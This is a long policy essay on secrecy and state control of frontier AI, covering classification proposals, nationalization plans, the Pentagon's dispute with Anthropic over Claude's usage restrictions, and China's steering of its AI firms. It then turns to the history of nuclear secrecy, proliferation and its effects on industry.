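In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described something close to what the critics fear. He said Biden administration officials had told him that two or three large companies, under close government control, would run AI. By his account, they added that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

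In 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein asked Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, about Andreessen's claim of two or three companies. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and pointed to the administration's record of promoting competition. He disputed the claim about companies but not the one about physics. Andreessen's account is one side of a private conversation, and his firm invests in startups that such a policy would have hurt. *Situational Awareness* nonetheless quotes him in support of tighter secrecy, because he had assumed that Chinese spies already had full access to American laboratories.

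Supporters of controls answer the charge about power mainly by comparing the risks of controls with the risks of going without them. Scher and colleagues admit that tracking researchers and centralizing AI computers could help an authoritarian government. They think the present course is much worse, because a private company could build a superintelligence with little public oversight and leave one to ten people in control of it. A halt would give societies time to build institutions that could govern such a system.

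Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could be careful if it led China by a year or two, but would have to rush if it led by only a month or two. Bostrom accepts that a world government might fall to a bad ideology and never allow an alternative, but he notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory protect the world from a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

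Whether the reply works depends on what would happen without the controls. If a few people would otherwise control a superintelligence, a treaty run by two governments might spread power more widely. If capable models would otherwise be available to almost everyone, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, the same treaty would concentrate it. The proposals also vary in how they would restrain the people in charge:

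| Proposal | Safeguards against abuse | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | In the surveillance scenario, masked identities and close monitoring of the officers | Safeguards for secrecy rules |
| *Situational Awareness*, chapter on security | None against the government, since the controls fall on staff and spies | Who could overrule the officials in charge |
| Mark and Scher | For licenses, clear standards, prompt decisions and court review; for research bans, the courts' test for prior restraints | New procedures for researchers whose work officials classify |
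| Scher and colleagues | Protection for whistleblowers, a cap of 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, and a review conference every three years | A way for individual researchers to challenge a ban, since only states can bring disputes |

Other states would have little say under the draft treaty. The United States and China would form its first Executive Council and decide by consensus whether to admit others. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them and put its own into effect without the other members' consent. Researchers could ask the technical body to clarify or move the line between permitted and forbidden work, but the two governments could veto any change. In his later paper, Scher warns that officials could misuse some of his 28 methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and leaves detailed safeguards to future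 work.

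## The view that the state should own or direct frontier AI

Classification would leave the AI laboratories in private hands and limit what their staff may reveal. Some people want the government to control the laboratories themselves. It could nationalize them by taking ownership of the firms or their assets. Under soft nationalization, the firms would stay private but the state would control them through contracts, licenses, equity stakes or emergency powers.

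Supporters of state control have two reasons for it, which public debate often treats as one. Some want it for security, so that the government can guard the model weights, decide who uses them and stay ahead of China. Others want it for democracy, because they think a few companies hold too much power and the public should take some of it back. The first group usually wants more secrecy than companies practice now, and the second usually wants less.

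### Nationalizing for security

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, only to selected organizations, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, this decision conceded the main premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. If so, a government may well ask why a company should choose who gets them.

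Members of Congress have begun to consider nationalizing advanced AI. The Cairo Review quotes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and interprets it as early contingency planning rather than an immediate plan. The entrepreneur Charles Jennings has called for nationalization under an AI commission.

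However, a government can secure a laboratory without owning it. Washington already grants security clearances to private defense contractors and inspects their buildings. Seizing a leading AI company would raise hard questions about compensation, antitrust law and the Constitution, so according to the Cairo Review, the US government is likely to avoid ownership unless a crisis forces it to take over.

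### Nationalizing for democracy

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in early June 2026 that the public take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The government would have voting shares and equal representation on each board, so it could block decisions that hurt citizens. A sovereign wealth fund would hold the stock and pass some of the profits from AI to the public.

President Donald Trump responded warmly. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes him as saying that, on economics, he and Sanders "have certain things that aren't that far apart". Trump suggested that the American public could become "a partner" of the companies, but gave no details. In the remarks quoted, he spoke about sharing wealth and did not mention board seats. A stake without votes would give the public money without changing who controls the companies.

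The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's worry about AI billionaires but doubt his remedy. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government that owns half of a company profits when the company grows, so it has a reason to relax regulations and suppress competitors. They point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies. In their view, the fund has not made those companies greener, and the money has made the government more reluctant to act on climate change.

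They would tax the companies to share the wealth, and would create a public option to influence how companies build AI. Public institutions would develop and run their own models, and private companies would have to match or beat them to win customers. A small Swiss example is Apertus, a language model that public researchers trained on a public supercomputer. Nathan Sanders and Schneier admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance.

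In August, Schneier and Sanders proposed nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies collapse. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that the two may never make a lasting profit, because their models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Under the proposal, the government would turn the companies' research arms into national laboratories overseen by Congress, and local or regional bodies would run the data centers like water or power utilities. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and anyone who wanted more could leave.

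This plan applies only if the companies fail, which they have not done. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that they hold dangerous power, because a company has little power over anyone if its rivals give away nearly the same product. The earlier proposal for a public option would work whether or not the companies prosper.

### How soft nationalization proceeds

An article in the Cairo Review predicts that the United States will gain control of AI companies in three stages, which it calls visibility, conditional permission and operational integration.

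Visibility means the government learns what companies are building. The companies report large training runs, computing clusters and safety incidents, and let officials test their models. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required some of this under the Defense Production Act. The June 2026 order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. This is voluntary, though several AI executives reportedly believe the government expects them to comply.

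Under conditional permission, companies need government approval for some of what they do. Officials may decide which customers can use a model, require the company to check customers' identities, or forbid it to publish the weights. The Commerce Department's June 12 directive to Anthropic had this kind of effect, although the government had no settled procedure for such decisions.

At the stage of operational integration, companies and security agencies come to depend on each other. Companies develop classified versions of their models and earn much of their income from defense contracts. The government may give them priority for chips and electricity, and may direct some of their computing capacity in a crisis. The companies would still have private shareholders, as weapons manufacturers do.

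The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials discover too late, heavy military dependence on AI, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Full nationalization would become a serious option only after a crisis or after the gentler measures had failed.

The stages can come in a different order. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, before the government had decided how to test new models or who could stop a release. By early 2026 the military depended on the company enough to quarrel with it over the terms.

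### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the mostly undisputed facts of the contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

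On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that the first threat implied the company was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

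Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, wrote that a hostile vendor could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a battle. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to the bans. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of technology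 that missions depend on.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The company also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Its bans were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing.

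Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the supply chain law. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*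 reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao stressed at the May hearing that AI models are unpredictable. That worry applies to every supplier, though, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The remaining reason was the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic in particular.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, and the Washington designation stands in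 the meantime.

Both sides in this dispute had a point about power. Elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how the military fights. But the bans also limited what the government could do to its own citizens, in an area where Anthropic thought the law had fallen behind. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so its refusal could not stop the military from getting AI, but it could make officials explain in public why they wanted the bans removed.

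### How Beijing steers its AI companies

According to The Cairo Review, China could nationalize its AI laboratories overnight, as many Americans assume, but it has little reason to because the government can already direct them in other ways. Companies must register their models with the authorities and pass cybersecurity reviews. Officials can also influence companies through party channels, government purchases, partnerships with state-owned firms and access to computing power.

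The agency that supervises China's largest state-owned companies has pushed them to build more computing capacity and support open-source AI. The country's latest five-year plan covers state purchases of computing services, model evaluation and national monitoring. A private laboratory that relies on state computers and sells to state customers has good reason to follow the government's priorities, even without orders.

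Beijing also has a reason to stop short of ownership. Its best laboratories rely on talented engineers who want good pay, freedom to experiment and contact with researchers abroad, and who might leave if the state took over. According to The Cairo Review, Beijing would probably consider harder measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious accident or political trouble, or if a war over Taiwan seemed close. It might also act if American laboratories reached a dangerous capability first, or if Chinese ones moved too much of their computing offshore. Even then it would probably begin with tighter licenses and mandatory access.

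Each country tends to see the other's measures as preparation for conflict. Chinese analysts cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let private safety rules override military demands. American analysts often say that Chinese laboratories are effectively state property. Yet the Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work, while Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency.

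### Objections and replies

Opponents warn that state control would reward companies for pleasing politicians. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators come to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies they oversee. Kahn ran the federal board that set airline routes and fares in the late 1970s, and concluded that only abolishing it would help passengers. The institute also cites a recent case, in which the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

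Nathan Sanders and Schneier partly agree, so they prefer taxes and public models to shares. Supporters of the senator's plan could answer that officials already favor some companies and punish others without owning any. The Anthropic dispute is evidence for this. But a government that owned half of each company would have more ways to do so, and the steel plant shows that officials use them.

A second worry is that state control would slow research. The R Street Institute argues that competing companies try many ideas, while officials would have to decide in advance which technical approaches deserve money. It notes that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown only a few years ago. Beijing's reluctance to take over China's AI laboratories is good evidence for this objection, since the Chinese government is not averse to state ownership.

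Schneier and Sanders reply that American public laboratories have produced major advances in spaceflight and nuclear power. They also think that rival companies waste energy and money by repeatedly training similar models. Slower research may even be a benefit for people who fear superintelligence, but those who want nationalization in order to beat China can't make that argument.

The most serious objection concerns what a president could do with the only advanced AI. Greg Lukianoff, who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, warns that "a government monopoly on advanced AI" could be used to censor people and distort the production of knowledge. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, has told fellow conservatives that "Central Government AI" could have even more total power over information and behavior.

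Senator Sanders replies that a handful of billionaires will otherwise decide the future of AI with almost no democratic input. But government control of AI doesn't guarantee public control. Congress could give a national laboratory an independent board and have its work published, or it could let the president appoint and dismiss the director. Schneier and Nathan Sanders rely on congressional oversight but don't explain how it would stop a president who ordered the laboratory to do something harmful.

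Nationalization might remove a company's ability to resist the government, as Anthropic did when it refused an order, published its reasons, sued, and won part of its case. A federal laboratory director who did the same would probably lose the job. If the government instead ran a public model that competed with several private companies, those companies could still refuse its orders.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposes that the government examine private models without owning or licensing them. Congress would require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. Evaluators could recommend changes but could not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could proceed with the release. OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping the final decision,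 and the plan would do little to stop a company from releasing a model after publishing alarming findings about it.

### Which proposals need secrecy

State control of frontier AI requires secrecy only for some purposes. A state must hide model weights to guard them from China, but it can share profits or run a public model without hiding them. The proposals also differ in whether they affect who can know about the AI, use it, give others access or escape scrutiny.

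| Proposal or practice | Does it need secrecy? | Power it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalization for security | Yes, to protect weights and methods | Knowledge, use and admission move to the executive, which outsiders could scrutinize less |
| Half the stock for the public | No, though companies could keep trade secrets | The government gains a share in decisions about admission |
| Failed companies as public laboratories | No, since the models would be open | Use spreads, and decisions about what to build move to public bodies |
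| The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" | Only for military operations | The military gains wider use, and a supplier loses a way to check it |
| Chinese steering | Little, since many companies publish their weights | The state gains influence over who builds and releases models |
| OpenAI's federal evaluation | Some, for classified tests | The government gains knowledge, and published findings help outsiders check companies |

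China's row shows that a state can gain great power over AI without hiding the technology. Openness would be hard to maintain in the public laboratories that Schneier and Nathan Sanders want. They want these laboratories to build useful tools rather than pursue artificial general intelligence, which they consider fanciful. But Anthropic held Mythos back because of what it could already do to ordinary software. The directors of a public laboratory that built such a model would have to either publish it or decide who may use it. American nuclear laboratories faced a similar choice earlier. The government owned the buildings, contractors ran them, and most of the weapons work stayed secret.

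## Did nuclear secrecy stop other states from getting the bomb?

Supporters and critics of secrecy both assume that it keeps a capability in few hands, and nuclear weapons provide the longest test of that assumption. American physicists began hiding their work on fission before anyone had a bomb, and 81 years after Hiroshima only nine states have nuclear weapons. But a bomb also takes rare materials, large factories and experienced people, and most governments have decided they don't want one. Any of these factors could explain the small number.

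### The physicists' silence and the wartime spies

The voluntary secrecy that Leo Szilard promoted started slowly and had gaps. In February 1939 he began asking physicists in the United States, Britain and France to withhold their fission papers, but the plan failed that year. Quist blames poor communication with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and disagreement among the Americans. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, but some useful work still got out. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper on plutonium, a new element that could fuel a bomb. Soon afterwards *Physical Review* published a Berkeley report with a clue to the same possibility, and the British embassy protested.

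A Soviet physicist concluded from the lack of articles about the atomic nucleus in American journals in 1940 and 1941 that the United States had classified the subject. Soviet scientists could also build on what others had already published. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway describes two of them who used a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, to estimate how much uranium a bomb would need. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper.

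The clearest gain from keeping results secret was that German physicists never saw the American measurements on graphite. According to Hatz (2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*), Katja Grace studied Szilard's secrecy campaign as a precedent for AI and found that it had at best limited or ambiguous success.

During the war, the American project gave each researcher only the information needed for their task. This rule also slowed the project itself. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that it had kept American physicists from realizing in 1940 that they could make enough material for a bomb. British scientists, who were free to share their findings with one another, worked this out and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard thought the United States would otherwise probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. He was a bitter critic of the rule, so he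 may have exaggerated the delay it caused.

Security officers caught about 1,500 people committing minor offenses, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF*. One contractor had left a classified file at a train station. But the officers did not suspect the spies. Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, count four at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Historians did not identify Seborer until 2019.

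Stolen secrets did little for a government that could not act on them. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the Soviet government did not act on it. German troops were advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 and made the bomb his highest priority only after Hiroshima.

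### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Holloway says the Soviet designers were under pressure to finish quickly, so they followed the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Fuchs had described in detail. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had saved the Soviets between one and two years, according to a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told D'Agostino (2021) that the Soviets used the stolen data mainly as a goal and a check on their own investigations. On either account, Soviet scientists and workers still had to do most of the work.

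The hardest part of building the Soviet bomb was getting uranium. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, tried to keep the world's supply under Western control and claimed that December that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the uranium and thorium. But in 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in their zone of Germany. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the Soviet project. About half were mining uranium or looking for it, while about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made bomb material.

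American officials misjudged the Soviet program partly because they trusted their control of materials. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that CIA analysts relied on Western export controls on equipment and on prewar geological surveys that showed little good uranium in Soviet territory. They discounted a source in a German factory whose reports implied that the Soviets were processing far more uranium than the surveys suggested they had. The analysts estimated mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and they repeated that estimate five days before the first Soviet test.

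Yet the Soviet program was also behind its own schedule. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, had first promised a bomb in 1947, but problems with the first plutonium reactor shut it down for a year. Even with detailed intelligence about a working design, the project took four years of all-out effort.

Steury adds that the Soviets had the "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb could work. The United States had revealed this at Hiroshima, and classification could not make it secret again.

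### Britain shut out and readmitted

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shut out Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped start the American project and then worked on it. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Senator Brien McMahon's original bill had offered some international exchange of scientific information. Congress was debating the bill when news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada, and lawmakers responded by tightly restricting data on both civilian and military uses. By then, the Soviets already had Fuchs's description of the bomb.

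Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, three years after the Soviet test. The cutoff probably delayed the British, who lost access to American data and plants, but it is hard to say by how much, because Britain was also short of money after the war. President Dwight Eisenhower thought the act had been a mistake. British officials told the historian John Baylis that many US scientists, defense officials and politicians agreed and worked with the British to repeal it.

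Congress loosened the law in 1951 and 1954, but mainly for reactors and materials. In 1958 it let the United States share weapons data and non-nuclear weapon parts, but only with nations that had made substantial progress on their own weapons. Only Britain qualified (Lowry, 2018). Eisenhower signed the amendments on July 2, and the two countries signed a sharing agreement the next day. In a memorandum approving it, Eisenhower (1958) noted that Britain had "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".

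Britain therefore had to build the bomb without American help before it could get American help. Only states that already had the basic knowledge could qualify. By 1958 the rule could not reduce the number of nuclear powers, but it let Washington decide which of them to strengthen. Of the four kinds of power, the United States had lost its monopoly on knowledge and use but kept the power to admit.

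### A student's design and a magazine's article

In the mid-1960s the US government tested how effective its nuclear secrecy was. Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, asked three young physicists who knew little about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* explains that the project, called the Nth Country Experiment, was meant to show whether a small nation could do the same. The physicists succeeded in designing a bomb on paper.

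John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear bomb in 1976, had a similar purpose. He described himself as a below-average physics student and reasoned that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could". He hoped this would persuade the federal government to guard plutonium more strictly. Instead, as Zhang and Henderson recount, the government classified his paper and made it illegal to distribute.

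Three years later the Department of Energy tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing the idea behind the hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The article's writer, Howard Morland, was a freelancer with little physics training who had worked out the idea by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021). Edward Teller, who co-invented the bomb, had written one of those encyclopedia articles. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy didn't make the country safe.

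On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Two days later the department's general counsel phoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data and asked the editors not to publish it. The next day an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The editors refused, and the government sued on March 8.

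Morland and the editors said everything in the article was already public and that other nations knew it or could find it out. The government replied that public facts can become secret when someone puts them together. Its main scientific witness was Hans Bethe. Officials had made cuts to his own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Bethe said he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programs knew the concepts in Morland's article.

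In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He conceded that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since it takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation skip "blind alleys" and get the weapon sooner. As an example, he described a French team in the late 1930s that overlooked an apparently simple point about chain reactions, a mistake that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

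Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage a free press in a way people could later repair, while wrongly letting it publish might help cause "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He did not think the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren was uneasy about a higher court deciding the case. At the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, he gave both sides a few hours to accept a panel of five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two journalists. The two sides did not settle, and he issued the injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

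Other people then gave the secret away. Physicists at the government's Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that the Department of Energy classified the letter and that seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the idea in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, and another newspaper printed that letter. Meanwhile, the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, and he replied in a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read.

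The government dropped its case, the appeals court dismissed it on October 1, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ever decided whether the government could use the born-secret rule to suppress a private article.

The government's lawsuit also confirmed that Morland was right. To win the injunction, the government had to present Bethe's statement that the article described essentially how the weapon worked. Before the lawsuit, a foreign weapons designer could have dismissed the article as one journalist's guess.

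Warren's fear that the article would speed the spread of hydrogen bombs has little support so far. He noted that only five countries had them 26 years after the first American test. In the 47 years since the article appeared, only India and North Korea have claimed to have tested one, and many outside experts doubt India's claim. The article may have saved one of these two countries some time. But if ignorance of the idea had been holding other countries back, more of them would probably have built the weapon after 1979.

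### Materials, skill and centrifuges

Most of what a bomb program needs cannot be written down. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money, and an institution that can manage a huge construction project. Wellerstein says that written information does not usually determine whether a state succeeds or fails in getting the bomb. He contrasts the bomb with a computer virus, whose code is the finished weapon.

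Some of the missing knowledge is skill. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they have not written down and perhaps cannot. Researchers learn tacit knowledge mostly by practice or by working beside someone who has it. Fifty years after Hiroshima, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that humanity could in effect uninvent nuclear weapons if the people with the practical skills to build them stopped using those skills and eventually died.

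If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, documents are a poor substitute for experts. A state that hides every blueprint but lets its weapons scientists work abroad could give away more weapons knowledge than one that publishes some blueprints and keeps its scientists at home. The argument also makes it less surprising that so few states have built the bomb, because a new program has to learn many of the same skills for itself even after stealing a design.

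The gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, shows how hard this barrier is to maintain. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early study for the commission by the contractor Union Carbide, which found that a fairly underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, though it would need help to do so quickly. In the 1960s the commission persuaded American companies to stop private centrifuge work.

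Secrecy did not stop the gas centrifuge from spreading. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them to make its bomb material. In 2004 he admitted running a smuggling ring that had supplied at least three nations, according to the Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

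But many states did not need smuggled technology. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT professor who had advised the State Department on nonproliferation, studied the history of centrifuge programs in about twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concluded that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries did so with few people and modest technical means. Kemp thinks technology was a real barrier until ordinary engineering caught up in the 1970s and 1980s.

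Kemp's research weakens the case for both export controls and secrecy. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he said the remaining hard part is running a research program at all. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at that. Libya never built a bomb even with Khan's help, which also fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about skill. However, Kemp studied only uranium enrichment. A state with centrifuges would still have to make a weapon and find a way to deliver it, and secrecy might slow those steps.

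Some direct evidence indicates that releasing information helped other states. Between 1955 and 1978 the US government declassified a great deal of nuclear data, partly to promote civilian power. Quist reports that some of it helped foreign weapons programs more than officials expected. Officials worried more about this after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy control some already declassified information. Quist does not say which programs benefited or how much time they saved.

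### The forecasts and the count

American leaders of the 1960s expected far more nuclear states than there are now. At a press conference on March 21, 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then raised the upper figure to 25 for the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). There were six by 1970, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons. India's nuclear explosion made it seven by 1975.

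US intelligence agencies were more accurate. That June, in *National Intelligence Estimate NIE 4-63* (1963), they predicted that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years. They also expected Israel to try to build one "unless deterred by outside pressure". Sixteen months later, they gave India a better than even chance of building a bomb but wrongly thought Israel's leaders had probably not decided, as Burr (2012) explains in *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*. The 1963 wording suggests that the analysts expected politics, more than missing knowledge, to determine whether Israel got the bomb.

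Secrecy does not seem to have been the main limit on the number of nuclear states, because few states joined them even as the secrets leaked and centrifuges became easier to make. Since 1979, only Pakistan and North Korea have joined for good. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the Soviet weapons they inherited. Kemp says most countries that could build a bomb, such as Italy and Sweden, did not. He thinks they held back because they valued their ties with countries such as the United States, and because many saw renouncing nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible country. Nearly all nations have joined the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1970, which commits members without the bomb not to get one.

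Wellerstein's most generous case for secrecy is that it may slow a weapons program and give diplomats more time. This is plausible for the first decade or so, when few people knew the basic ideas. If Dean was right about Fuchs, keeping him out of Los Alamos might have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or two, and the cutoff probably delayed the British one somewhat too. Both countries got the bomb anyway, because their governments wanted it and had the scientists and industry to build it.

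Secrecy can explain much less of why so few states got the bomb after the 1970s. By then a state with ordinary engineers could learn to enrich uranium, and a student could sketch a bomb from library books. Governments without a bomb mostly lacked one because they had chosen not to build it, because allies protected or pressured them, or because they could not manage the project. The delay that secrecy caused may still have mattered a great deal, since it gave governments a few extra years to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty before more states had weapons to give up.

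## Which firms and inventors nuclear and patent secrecy favored

Secrecy did little to stop determined governments from building the bomb, but it could still affect which Americans worked on nuclear technology and profited from it. Critics of secrecy would expect it to favor firms that already worked for the government. This can be tested against the histories of reactors, uranium enrichment and laser fusion, and against the thousands of patent applications that the government has ordered inventors to keep secret.

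### A monopoly run by contractors

Attorney General Herbert Brownell said in a speech (Department of Justice, 1957) that Congress had created a "Government monopoly" over atomic energy in 1946, when fear of the bomb overshadowed its commercial promise. Under the 1946 act, the Atomic Energy Commission owned the reactors that made bomb material and the material itself. In a study of the born-secret rule for the House Committee on Government Operations, printed with its 1980 report, the historian Richard Hewlett found that the commission opened most basic science to unclassified research in August 1948 but kept secret anything involving fission or the properties of uranium and plutonium. In practice, an engineer who wanted to design a reactor had to work for the government or one of its contractors.

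Contractors did most of the nuclear work, hiring the staff and managing the government's laboratories and plants. The University of California ran Los Alamos and later Livermore, and Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and a reactor laboratory in New York. Westinghouse ran the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh, which designed reactors for submarines.

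Contractors seldom got patents from this work. The government required wartime staff to assign their inventions to it, and the 1954 act let the commission keep requiring this for research it paid for. But contractors did get staff who had learned to design and run reactors at public expense while nobody else was allowed to. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about tacit knowledge, these people were worth more to a company than the documents.

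In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar association committee on atomic energy, told Congress that the government had fenced off "an entire science, a wholly new industry". He noted that it had not done this to electronics, chemistry or aircraft, which were just as important to defense. The commission's director of classification, J. G. Beckerly, agreed that it was pointless to withhold reactor data that other countries had already published, but he still wanted to protect the critical details of reactor cores.

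### Access permits

In February 1954, Eisenhower asked Congress to loosen the law. The act Congress passed that August let private companies own reactors under license. It also let them see Restricted Data on certain subjects if they followed the commission's security rules.

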